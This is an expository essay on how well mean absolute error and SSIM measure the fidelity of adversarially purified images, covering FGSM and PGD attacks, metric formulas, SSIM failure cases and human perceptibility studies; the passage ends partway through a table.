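# How far SSIM and mean absolute error can show that an adversarially defended image is faithful

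## What MAE and SSIM measure, and what is asked of a defended image

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get the label wrong. One family of defences, called purification, passes every incoming picture through a denoiser, an image compressor or a generative model before classification. The output is the defended image. Alongside accuracy, papers on these defences often report how closely the defended image matches the original. Two common measures are the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average absolute difference between corresponding pixel values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. Whether a good score is evidence that the defence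 has undone the attack depends on how the attacks work, what the formulas compute and what the defence has to achieve.

### Attacks and purification

The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes how the classifier's loss (a number that is high when the answer is wrong) changes with each pixel value, keeps only the sign of that change, and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss:

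$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here x is the clean image, y its true label and θ the classifier's parameters. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel value. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, writes this limit as ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x′ is the attacked image, and also requires every value in x′ to stay between 0 and 1 so that it is still a valid picture. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels out of the 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image. Goodfellow and colleagues used a smaller budget in their best-known demonstration. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the classification of a photograph by GoogLeNet (an image classifier from Google) from panda to gibbon.

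They explain why so small a change is enough by considering a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with n even though ε stays fixed, and a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. MAE divides the total change by n, so it stays at ε however large the picture is. Random noise of the same size has an expected contribution of zero to the weighted sum, so in many cases it has essentially no effect. A random pattern of +ε and −ε thus has the same MAE as an FGSM pattern, but only the FGSM pattern is likely to change the label. On a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with ε at 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

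Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step. The attacker takes many steps smaller than ε and after each one brings the image back within the budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes an early version by Kurakin and colleagues, which clips the result to the same ε and finds better adversarial images than the single step does. Madry and colleagues made PGD central to their account of robustness in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They treat training as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. They use PGD to solve the inner problem.

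Purification puts a purifier P in front of the classifier f, so the whole system outputs f(P(x′)). An oblivious attack runs PGD against f alone, so P only has to remove a pattern that wasn't designed to survive it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker follows the gradient through both P and f, averages over several runs if P is random, and substitutes a smooth approximation for any step that has no useful gradient, such as the rounding inside a compressor. Robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the defended system labels correctly, can differ a great deal between the two kinds of attack, so a figure is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. The attack also determines which images the purifier produces, so an MAE or SSIM from an oblivious attack describes different defended images from those an adaptive attack would produce.

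### The formulas

Let x be the clean image, y the image under comparison and n the number of pixel values, counting each colour channel separately. Then

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i| \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where L is the range of possible values, 255 for 8-bit images. MAE has the units of the pixels themselves. The mean squared error (MSE) weights large errors more heavily: one value that is off by 40 counts as much as twenty-five values that are off by 8, whereas under MAE it counts as much as five. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is MSE on a logarithmic scale in decibels, turned round so that higher is better. None of the three takes any account of where an error lies or what its neighbours look like.

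The budget sets a baseline for these scores. No pixel of an adversarial image differs from the clean one by more than ε, so its MAE cannot exceed ε. With a budget of 8/255, a purifier that returned every image unchanged would leave the attack fully in place, yet its output would have an MAE of at most 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale and a PSNR of at least 30 dB, which is within the usual range for lossy compression.

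SSIM came out of dissatisfaction with squared error as a guide to what people see. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the hypothesis that human vision is highly adapted to extracting structure from a scene. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of illumination and reflectance, and the structure of the objects does not depend on the illumination. They therefore separated average brightness and contrast from the remaining pattern and compared the three in turn. For a pair of matching patches x and y, with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σxy, the three comparisons are

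$$l = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_x\mu_y}{C_1 + \mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2} \qquad c = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_x\sigma_y}{C_2 + \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2} \qquad s = \frac{C_3 + \sigma_{xy}}{C_3 + \sigma_x\sigma_y}$$

With C₃ set to C₂/2, their product simplifies to the form that most software computes:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

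The constants keep the fractions stable where a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. They are C₁ = (0.01L)² and C₂ = (0.03L)², or about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 somewhat arbitrary and found their results insensitive to them. L must match the pixel scale. If someone rescales a picture to the range 0 to 1 but leaves L at 255, the constants become much larger than the other terms, and almost any pair of pictures scores close to 1.

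The patches come from a sliding window of 11 × 11 pixels. Each pixel in the window has a weight wᵢ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so the centre counts most, and the weights add up to 1. The local statistics are weighted averages:

$$\mu_x = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad \sigma_x^2 = \sum_i w_i (x_i-\mu_x)^2 \qquad \sigma_{xy} = \sum_i w_i (x_i-\mu_x)(y_i-\mu_y)$$

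Each window position gives one SSIM value, and these values form a map of where the two pictures differ. Papers normally report the plain average of this map. The average is 1 only when the pictures are identical, and a single window can score below zero when light and dark are reversed in one of the pictures.

A patch of four equally weighted pixels is enough to show how MAE and SSIM differ. The clean values are 100, 120, 140 and 160. In one altered version every pixel is brighter by 8, and in the other the pixels are alternately brighter and darker by 8.

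| Patch | Values | MAE | MSE | Mean | Variance | Covariance with clean | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100, 120, 140, 160 | 0 | 0 | 130 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Brightened | 108, 128, 148, 168 | 8 | 64 | 138 | 500 | 500 | 0.998 |
| Alternating | 108, 112, 148, 152 | 8 | 64 | 130 | 404 | 420 | 0.934 |

For the alternating patch the means agree, so the brightness part equals 1, and the rest is (2 × 420 + 58.5) / (500 + 404 + 58.5), which is 0.934. MAE and MSE are the same for both alterations, but SSIM barely falls for the even brightening and falls rather more for the change of pattern. The size of the drop also depends on the background. The same alternating change to a nearly flat patch of 128, 130, 132 and 134 lowers SSIM to 0.45, with MAE still at 8. This is by design, since people notice a disturbance less where a picture is already busy, an effect known as contrast masking.

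A more recent kind of score replaces hand-written formulas with a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced one such score, LPIPS, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. LPIPS feeds both pictures through a network usually trained for another task, such as classifying photographs. At several layers, it scales the network's activations at each position to unit length, subtracts one picture's activations from the other's, multiplies each channel by a weight and squares the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. In the standard version, the network stays fixed and only the channel weights are fitted to human judgements. For these judgements, people saw an original patch with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues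 report that LPIPS agrees with such choices better than SSIM does, but its network may itself be vulnerable to adversarial attack.

### Four claims behind one number

A single fidelity figure in a paper on purification often has to support four different claims:

1. The defended image is close to its own clean image.
2. It looks right to a person.
3. It shows the same content.
4. The classifier labels it correctly, even under an adaptive attack.

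MAE and SSIM both measure fidelity, or closeness to the clean image, but they define closeness differently. Duanmu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* that people in the field say "image quality" for historical reasons, though "similarity" or "fidelity" would be more precise for any score that compares a picture with a reference. They add that researchers frequently confuse quality with perceptual similarity. Calling these scores "quality" makes it easy to mistake a claim about similarity for one about quality.

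Whether a defended image looks right depends on its viewers, and it can mean several things. Viewers may be unable to tell the defended image from the clean one when they see the two side by side. They may also notice a difference but not mind it. Wang and colleagues give the example of multiplying all intensities by a common factor, which is plainly visible but hardly objectionable. Or the defended image may look entirely natural on its own while differing in detail from the original. This last property is realism, which can be judged without reference to a particular original.

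A picture's content is what it depicts, and the part that determines this can be small. Because MAE is an average, it limits how much a picture can have changed, but not where. If the MAE is 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, at most 2% of the values can have changed by half the full range or more. In a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, 2% is about a thousand pixels, or a square of roughly 32 by 32, which is enough to hold a whole digit or the symbol on a road sign.

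Correct labelling under attack is the requirement least connected to the formulas, because the classifier f appears in none of them. An FGSM image is very close to its clean image but gets the wrong label, while a picture brightened all over may have a much larger MAE and keep the right label. Fidelity determines accuracy under attack only when it is perfect. If P returned the exact clean image for every picture an attacker could submit, MAE would be 0, SSIM would be 1, and the defended system would be as accurate under attack as the bare classifier is on clean images. Real purifiers leave some error, and its effect on the label depends on whether it points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

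Both scores also need the clean image as a reference. In a benchmark, experimenters have it because they made the adversarial image from it. In deployment, the defence receives only the submitted image. An operator can still compute MAE between the purifier's input and output, but this measures how much the purifier changed the image, and a low value on an adversarial input may mean that the perturbation is still there. MAE and SSIM can therefore help in choosing a defence beforehand, using images whose originals are known, but they cannot monitor fidelity once the defence is running.

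### The case for the two scores

Researchers still have good reasons to use these scores. MAE takes one pass over the pixels. SSIM takes a few local averages, which is little enough computation for use at a very large scale. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the streaming and social media industries use SSIM and its multi-scale variant to control the encoding of many billions of pictures and videos a year. Neither score contains trained weights, so two laboratories can compare results without first agreeing on a network, and neither depends on a model that an attacker could fool. The error map and the SSIM map also show where a purifier damaged the image.

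SSIM scores are repeatable only if an author names the implementation and its settings. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared widely used implementations and called the result a "bendable ruler". Some use a Gaussian window and others a square one, some shrink large pictures first, and they treat the borders differently. The borders matter a lot in small pictures. In the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a standard test set for classifiers, an 11 × 11 window fits entirely inside the picture at 484 positions. Software that pads the edges and computes a value at all 1,024 pixels therefore takes more than half of its values from windows that contain some padding.

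Human judgment also supports SSIM. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.990 for shifted brightness, 0.917 for stretched contrast, 0.775 for speckled noise, 0.705 for blur and 0.695 for heavy JPEG compression. This ordering is much closer to how the pictures look than five equal scores. They also started from a noisy picture with an SSIM of 0.302 and searched for the highest and lowest SSIM possible at the same MSE. The highest they found was 0.934, for a picture in which the local structures of the original remained clearly visible. The lowest was −0.541, for a picture in which the contrast of some parts was reversed.

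For the main test, Wang and colleagues compressed 29 colour photographs to many levels, producing 175 JPEG and 169 JPEG2000 images. Between 13 and 20 people rated each JPEG image and 25 rated each JPEG2000 image, on a continuous scale marked from "Bad" to "Excellent". The researchers adjusted for each person's rating habits, removed outliers and averaged the ratings for each image. They then fitted a curve from each score to the average ratings and measured how well the score predicted them.

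| Score | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation | Predictions far from the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.905 | 0.901 | 15.7% |
| Sarnoff model of human vision | 0.956 | 0.947 | 6.4% |
| SSIM without the constants | 0.866 | 0.863 | 18.9% |
| SSIM | 0.967 | 0.963 | 4.1% |

SSIM came first on every measure, with no training on the ratings beyond the curve fitted to every metric's scores. The study compared it with PSNR, but PSNR's rank correlation also holds for MSE, apart from its sign, because the two rank images in opposite orders. Without its constants, SSIM did worse than PSNR, which the researchers attributed to instability in nearly flat regions. The study did not test pixel MAE. The "MAE" column in its results gives the average error of the predicted ratings, so the study offers no direct support for pixel MAE as a guide to what people see.

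This is solid evidence that SSIM follows human ratings of compressed photographs better than squared error does, although PSNR, at 0.905, was still useful. The viewers were mostly male college students, and every image they rated came from one of two compressors. The test included no adversarial perturbations, denoiser outputs or generated images. Applying the result to purifiers is therefore an extrapolation, and SSIM is known to disagree with human judgment on some kinds of image change.

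## Image pairs on which SSIM contradicts the eye

The most detailed collection of such disagreements comes from computer graphics. In *Understanding SSIM*, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020) ran the original SSIM script on synthetic pairs, such as plain greys and checkerboards, and on photographs and rendered scenes. For each pair they drew the SSIM map, then examined its brightness (l), contrast (c) and pattern (s) parts separately to see which had produced the result. They judged for themselves which differences were visible, using one calibrated monitor, and ran no viewer study. The lack of a viewer study matters little when the pair is white and an obvious grey, but more for the photographs, where they present some of their verdicts as opinions.

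### Plain greys

A plain patch has no contrast, so c and s both equal 1 and the score depends on l alone. A little algebra puts l in a more telling form:

$$l = 1 - \frac{(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}$$

The numerator is the squared difference in brightness between the two patches, and the denominator grows with their brightness. With pixel values from 0 to 1, C₁ is only 0.0001, so the denominator is tiny near black and large near white. The scores in this table were calculated from the formula and do not come from the paper.

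| Clean patch | Altered patch | MAE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.62 |
| 0 (black) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 (white) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.98 |

The second and third rows have the same MAE, yet one SSIM is near the bottom of the scale and the other near the top. The pairs that Nilsson and Akenine-Möller tested follow the same pattern. A black patch against one of brightness 2/255 scored low although they could hardly see a difference, while some pairs that differed obviously scored as nearly identical. Black against 26/255 scored about 0.01. Brightening the second patch from there to full white lowers SSIM only to about 0.0001, so nine-tenths of the brightness range changes the score by only about 0.01.

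SSIM divides by brightness because of Weber's law, the finding that the smallest noticeable change in brightness is roughly proportional to the background brightness. Wang and colleagues claimed only a qualitative match with the law. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that the law describes a spot against its surroundings within one picture, whereas SSIM compares the same spot in two pictures. The standard sRGB encoding of ordinary image files also gives dark tones a disproportionately large share of the available values, so dividing by brightness corrects for them a second time.

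SSIM can miss a change in colour because people usually convert both pictures to grey before computing it, and many different colours share one grey. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller lowered the red, green or blue value of a plain colour until SSIM reached about 0.99, and the change was still obvious. Wang and colleagues had found that including colour made little difference on their compressed photographs, but warned against assuming this in general.

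### Fine patterns and noise

The lowest possible scores for c and s come from checkerboards with squares one pixel wide. A plain mid-grey of 128/255 against a black-and-white checkerboard scores 0.0036, and a checkerboard against its own inverse scores −0.9964. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller argue that a viewer may be unable to tell the images in either pair apart on a fine enough screen or from far enough away. This is convincing for the inverted checkerboards, which blur to the same grey, but less so for the other pair. On an sRGB display, a value of 128 emits about 22% of the light of full white, while the checkerboard emits half, so the plain patch should look darker from any distance. The inverted checkerboards also get the worst possible MAE, 1, because every pixel changes by the full range.

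Comparing a smooth black-to-white ramp with its mirror image shows how the constant C₃ affects the pattern part, s. When the ramp is 256 pixels wide, s is 0.86. It falls to −0.10 at 64 pixels and −0.90 at 16, even though a small reversed ramp in a large picture would surely bother people less than a big one. The scores differ because narrower ramps are steeper. In the 256-pixel ramp, neighbouring pixels differ by one level out of 255, so the variance in a window is only about 2, and C₃, about 29 on that scale, hides the reversal. In the 16-pixel ramp, the variance is several hundred, so C₃ has little effect.

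The same competition between variance and constants decides how SSIM scores a noisy picture, which is the case closest to an adversarial image. Suppose that an attacker moves each pixel up or down by ε with equal probability, independently of the picture. The average brightness stays the same, so l is 1. The covariance with the clean patch equals the clean patch's variance, v, and the variance of the altered patch is v + ε². Apart from chance variation within a window, the formula then reduces to

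$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2v + C_2}{2v + C_2 + \epsilon^2}$$

C₂ is 0.0009 on the 0-to-1 scale. The next table, also calculated from the formula, compares a flat mid-grey patch (v = 0) with a textured patch of variance 0.01, whose pixels typically differ from their average by about 25 levels out of 255.

| Noise | MAE | SSIM, flat patch | SSIM, textured patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2/255 | 0.008 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
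| ±4/255 | 0.016 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| ±8/255 | 0.031 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ±16/255 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.84 |

On a flat patch, SSIM reaches one half when ε² equals C₂, at ε = 0.03 or 7.65/255. The common budget of 8/255 is therefore almost exactly where the flat-patch score depends most on C₂, a constant that Wang and colleagues called somewhat arbitrary. Venkataramanan and colleagues explain why SSIM penalizes noise less on busy backgrounds by assuming that C₂ is much smaller than the local variance. That assumption fails in a flat patch, where the score depends on the size of the noise relative to C₂, not to the local variance.

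An attacked image's mean SSIM therefore depends heavily on how much of it is smooth. Noise of ±8/255 gives a mean of about 0.91 if a tenth of the picture is flat and the rest has the texture above, but about 0.53 if nine-tenths is flat. MAE is 0.031 in both cases. SSIM falls much less where a real attack, unlike random noise, pushes whole neighbourhoods in one direction, but smooth areas still lower the mean wherever the perturbation varies from pixel to pixel.

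SSIM can overstate how well a purifier works, because the flat parts of a picture are the easiest to denoise and denoising them raises SSIM the most. For example, a picture that is half flat and half textured might have a mean SSIM of 0.72 after the attack. A purifier that cleaned the flat half perfectly and left the textured half unchanged would raise the mean to 0.98, but would only halve the MAE, from 0.031 to 0.016. The textured half, which may well contain the object that the classifier has to label, would still have its full perturbation.

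### Photographs and rendered scenes

SSIM's failures on synthetic patches also occur in more ordinary pictures, most often because of dark regions. In a compressed photograph, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller saw heavy damage in the detailed areas, but a slight difference in the dark greys dominated the SSIM map. In a photograph with evenly spread noise, both l and c made the map show striking differences in all the dark regions, although they thought the noise was harder to see there. On a black patch, noise of ±8/255 loses its negative half because no pixel can go below zero. The MAE is therefore half what it is on a flat mid-grey patch, yet SSIM is 0.23, less than half its mid-grey value.

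SSIM has the opposite problem in bright areas, where its luminance term, l, penalizes large changes too little. In a heavily blurred photograph, the sun lost much of its intensity, but the SSIM map showed little difference there. In a picture of the moon, the surface changed brightness substantially but received a better score than a line of dark text that most people would struggle to see.

SSIM's supporters have an answer to some of these cases. Duanmu and colleagues count brightness and contrast shifts as "nonstructural", because they leave the objects in the scene intact and a simple adjustment of pixel values would restore the original. By that standard, a high score for a picture brightened all over is correct. The answer doesn't cover the sun example, because no single adjustment of pixel values undoes a blur. SSIM works window by window, so its brightness component treats a local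 loss of light the same way as an even dimming of the whole picture.

High-contrast edges also hide errors. In one photograph with an error spread over the whole image, the SSIM map and all three of its parts were almost white along the edges. In a rendered scene with different amounts of grain, SSIM was very high in a wide band along each edge of a rubbish bin, although the grain was equally strong on both sides. The band follows from the noise formula. A window half on a grey of 0.2 and half on a grey of 0.8 has a variance of 0.09, and noise of ±8/255 then scores 0.995. A few pixels away, where the window no longer includes the edge, the score drops to 0.48. People do notice noise less near strong detail, but the width of the band comes from the 11-pixel window rather than from human vision.

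The image pair most like an adversarial pattern uses a photograph of Einstein. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller made the reference by adding 6 levels to alternate pixels and subtracting 6 from the others, in a checkerboard, and made the test image with the opposite checkerboard. They claim that these changes have little or no visual impact, yet SSIM was negative at many pixels. Where the original photograph is flat, the formula gives −0.10. A difference of 12 levels per pixel can therefore score lower than unrelated content, even though a viewer at a normal distance sees two very similar portraits.

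SSIM can also give good scores to visible flaws. In one rendering, a green floor with blotchy stains scored well, though Nilsson and Akenine-Möller found the stains disturbing. In another pair, the SSIM map marked a nearly invisible spot beneath a statue of the Buddha but not a change of light in the background.

### The reply from compression, and how often SSIM fails

Wang and colleagues wrote that they intended SSIM for general use, not only for compression. Checkerboards and hand-picked renderings are therefore relevant to judging it, even though they first tested it on ordinary distortions such as compression.

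SSIM agrees closely with viewers' ratings of compressed images, but less closely when other distortions are included. Venkataramanan and colleagues tested it on TID2013, a public collection of 3,000 images made by applying 24 kinds of distortion, at five strengths, to 25 originals. Using the same implementation throughout, they found a rank correlation between SSIM and viewers' ratings of 0.917 on the compressed images and 0.628 on the full collection. On an older collection, whose five kinds of distortion were all compression, transmission errors, blur or noise, the figures were 0.965 and 0.925. The wider gap on TID2013 is partly due to its colour distortions, which SSIM can't detect when computed only on greyscale, and other implementations reached up to 0.755 on the full collection. TID2013 also includes denoised images and several kinds of noise, which resemble a purifier's output more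 closely than compression does, but the figure for the full collection doesn't separate them from the other distortions.

Measurements of human vision help explain where SSIM and the eye disagree. *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 metrics in the way vision scientists test people. In one test, the metric compares a plain grey field with the same field containing a faint patch of stripes, and the researchers vary the width and contrast of the stripes. They then check whether the metric's output rises with the visibility of the stripes, as predicted by a model fitted to human data. On this narrow task, SSIM did worse than PSNR, the measure it was meant to improve on. SSIM's alignment score was 0.062, against 0.428 for PSNR, which responds equally to all stripe widths.

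This happens because SSIM responds most to the finest stripes, whereas people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width, at 2 to 4 light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. At the 60 pixels per degree that Hammou and colleagues assumed, each of these cycles covers 15 to 30 pixels, which is wider than SSIM's window. Inside a window, a broad stripe looks much like a change of brightness, which lowers the score very little on a mid-grey. This fits both the blotchy floor that scored well and the Einstein portraits that scored badly. The multi-scale version of SSIM, which also compares shrunken copies of the two pictures, reached 0.682.

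Hammou and colleagues also found that SSIM takes little account of contrast masking. This seems to conflict with the noise table and with a photograph from Duanmu and colleagues, in which noise is more visible on a girl's smooth face than on her patterned scarf and the SSIM map shows the same difference. The constant C₂ may explain part of the conflict, because it outweighs the background's contribution until the background varies by more than about 5 levels out of 255. Faint patterns therefore barely change the score, while strong textures change it a lot.

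Other evidence from outside photography is mixed. *Limitations of the SSIM quality metric in the context of diagnostic imaging* (2015) tested SSIM on simulated CT scans and found much the same faults: it underestimates distortion near hard edges, is unstable where variance is low and is insensitive where intensity is high. In graphics, Nilsson and Akenine-Möller cite a user study by Čadík and colleagues in which SSIM, among other measures, gave contradictory results across distortions. They also cite work by Whittle and colleagues in which multi-scale SSIM did well on grainy renderings.

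No one yet knows how often SSIM misjudges natural photographs. Rating studies include too few images to settle the question; Duanmu and colleagues put the largest at 10,000. They favour searching for counterexamples instead. A computer looks for two images that one metric scores alike and a rival metric scores very differently, and people then say which looks better. *Group MAD Competition?* applied this method to 94,880 distorted versions of 4,744 natural photographs. Because such a search selects the hardest pairs, it can rank metrics but can't give a failure rate for typical pictures. However, skies, walls, shadows and sharp outlines are common in photographs, and each changes how a given amount of noise affects the SSIM score.

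## When people notice a perturbation

The ratings that support SSIM came from people viewing compressed photographs or ordinary damage such as blur and noise. A few studies have shown people adversarial perturbations instead. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) tests MAE and SSIM most directly. The researchers measured how strong a change had to be before people noticed it, then checked whether the scores agreed at that point. They had also surveyed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 used a pixel p-norm to measure perturbation size. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and the rest assumed without evidence that the norm matched perception or gave no reason.

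A p-norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute differences at each pixel value, each raised to the power p. With p = 1 this is the L1 distance, which is MAE times the number of values. With p = 2 it is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the product of MSE and the number of values. Larger differences count for more as p grows, and at p = ∞ only the largest one counts, which is what the budget ε limits.

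### The test

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change at which a viewer says that an image differs from the original. If a norm matched perception, each picture would have a threshold distance, and viewers would notice every change beyond it and none below it. All just-noticeable versions of a picture would then be the same distance from the original, whatever kind of change produced them. Finding two kinds of change that become noticeable at different distances would therefore show that the norm doesn't match perception, even if the threshold is unknown. Likewise, if SSIM matched perception, it would give all just-noticeable versions of a picture the same score.

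Sen and colleagues altered photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat in ten ways. Each photograph had 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values. Eight of the alterations were artificial and changed one, 288, 30,603 or all of the values, either in red alone or in all three colours. The changed pixels formed a central box, scattered dots or a patch over the animal's eyes. The researchers moved every affected value by the same number of levels, a, raising it if it was below 128 and lowering it otherwise. The other two alterations were patterns from FGSM and PGD attacks on Inception V3, an image classifier, which the researchers made weaker or stronger by scaling.

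Viewers began with the original image and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change step by step. They submitted the image when they thought it had become just noticeably different, and they could return to the original at any time. The researchers recruited 68 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each did 30 of these trials and four attention checks, in which the image suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The analysis covers only the 42 people who stopped within two steps of that point in all four checks.

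The artificial patterns make it possible to test every norm at once. If a pattern changes s values by a levels each, its distance from the original is

$$\|x - x_0\|_p = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two patterns that change the same number of values have the same s, so viewers should notice them at the same a, whatever p is.

### What viewers noticed

The table gives the median result for five of the changes to the panda. The MAE column is calculated from the medians that Sen and colleagues report.

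| Change to the panda | Values changed | Levels per value when just noticeable | MAE in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 0.03 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 0.06 |
| Central box, all three colours | 30,603 | 6 | 0.68 |
| FGSM | nearly all | about 4 | 4.0 |
| Whole picture, all three colours | 268,203 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The values in the MAE column differ by a factor of nearly 300, although they would all be the same if MAE matched perception. The median L1 distance was 1,068,581 for FGSM and 8,928 for the scattered coloured dots, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of distances came from the same distribution (p = 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹). People notice a few strong dots, but MAE averages them over more than a quarter of a million values. An MAE of one level is only a quarter of what viewers needed to notice FGSM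 on the panda, but about thirty times what they needed to notice the dots.

FGSM moves nearly every value by the same amount, so the MAE of 4.0 in the FGSM row corresponds to an ε of about 4/255, half the common budget of 8/255. A typical viewer who could flip back to the original would therefore notice an FGSM attack at the full budget on this picture. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) also disputes the common claim that attacks are imperceptible, and points out that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably against a robust network.

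Changing p does not make the norms match what viewers notice. In the cat image, viewers noticed a change to 288 red values at 37 levels when the values lay around the eyes, but only at 62 levels when they were scattered (p-value 9.5 × 10⁻⁶). At equal strength, these two patterns are the same size under every norm. In the panda image, viewers noticed a change to a central box at a lower strength than a change to the whole picture, although at any given strength the change to the box is smaller under every finite p above zero. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

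MSE and PSNR fail in a similar way. For the macaw, the median L2 distance was about 1,049 for PGD and 4,402 for the change to the whole picture. These distances correspond to PSNRs of 42 dB and 29.5 dB, so two versions that viewers found equally hard to tell from the original differed by more than 12 dB.

Sen and colleagues also rejected SSIM. They computed it with a plain 7 × 7 window and found that the scores differed between pandas just noticeably altered by FGSM and pandas just noticeably altered by fading the whole picture towards grey (p = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹). Fading mostly moves neighbouring pixels together, so it mainly affects the brightness part of the formula, while FGSM can push them in opposite directions and so affects the pattern part. Viewers tolerated more than twice as large a change per value from fading as from FGSM, which gives some support to SSIM's design. The p-value shows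 that the scores differed but not by how much, and a test for exact equality would reject almost any formula if enough people took part. The 120-fold gap in L1 distance is much stronger evidence against MAE than this result is against SSIM.

### The measure that came closest

No measure passed the test, but Sen and colleagues also looked for the one that came closest. For each measure, they divided every just-noticeable distance by the distance from the original to a black picture, then computed the standard deviation across all viewers and kinds of change. The pixel 3-norm had the smallest standard deviation, ahead of SSIM and the other norms. It gives even more weight to large errors than MSE does. Before the root is taken, one value that is off by 40 counts as much as 125 values that are off by 8.

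This ranking is less secure than the tests because it depends on how each measure is scaled. For example, squaring the L2 distance would keep the images in the same order, so it would not make the measure a better guide to perception. But just-noticeable distances are small fractions of the distance to black, and squaring them would make both the distances and their spread much smaller. The squared measure would then appear to fit viewers far better. A different scaling could also change the comparison between the 3-norm and SSIM, and Sen and colleagues still found considerable variation in the 3-norm.

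The study is also limited because it used only three photographs and viewers worked on their own screens. They watched each change grow in place and could return to the original, which probably made them more sensitive than someone who sees one picture once. The eight artificial patterns are useful for testing norms, but few purifiers would leave marks like a box or scattered red dots.

### Choosing the closest image

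MAE did rather better in a task where all the candidates came from one source. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) showed 20 students and researchers a small picture and up to 20 altered versions that a classifier mislabelled. For each of ten originals, the viewers picked the five versions they judged closest to it. On average, a viewer's choices differed from the group's by 0.73 picks, while the five versions with the smallest L1 distance differed from the group's choices by 1.18 picks.

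Salamati and colleagues conclude that L1 ranks images differently from people, but their figures are quite favourable to MAE, which ranks images of one size as L1 does. By their formula, the L1 selection shared about 3.8 of its five picks with an average viewer, while two viewers shared 4.2 to 4.3. Picking five at random from 20 would give an overlap of 1.25 on average, or somewhat more where there were fewer candidates. Each set of candidates came from a single run of one search method, so the images probably differed more in the strength of the change than in its kind. MAE can rank such images reasonably well and still fail badly when comparing scattered dots with a change to the whole picture.

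### Spotting an attack without the original

People usually see a picture without the original beside it. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested this situation with four attacks that stop a face-recognition system from matching two photographs of the same person. Workers on Mechanical Turk first saw an example of a strong attack. They then looked at ten faces, some of them digitally altered, and classed each as altered, unaltered or uncertain. Eleven people judged each face, and the researchers measured how often the majority was right across 100 faces, where guessing would give about 50%.

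They reported structural dissimilarity (DSSIM), which is usually defined as (1 − SSIM)/2, so 0 means the two images are identical. Four of their settings show how DSSIM compares with what people noticed.

| Attack and budget | Average L2 distance | Average DSSIM | Faces judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, 20 | 6.7 | 0.033 | 54% |
| Square, 12 | 8.5 | 0.033 | 71% |
| Square, 18 | 13.2 | 0.056 | 99% |
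| NES, 50 | 9.1 | 0.062 | 82% |

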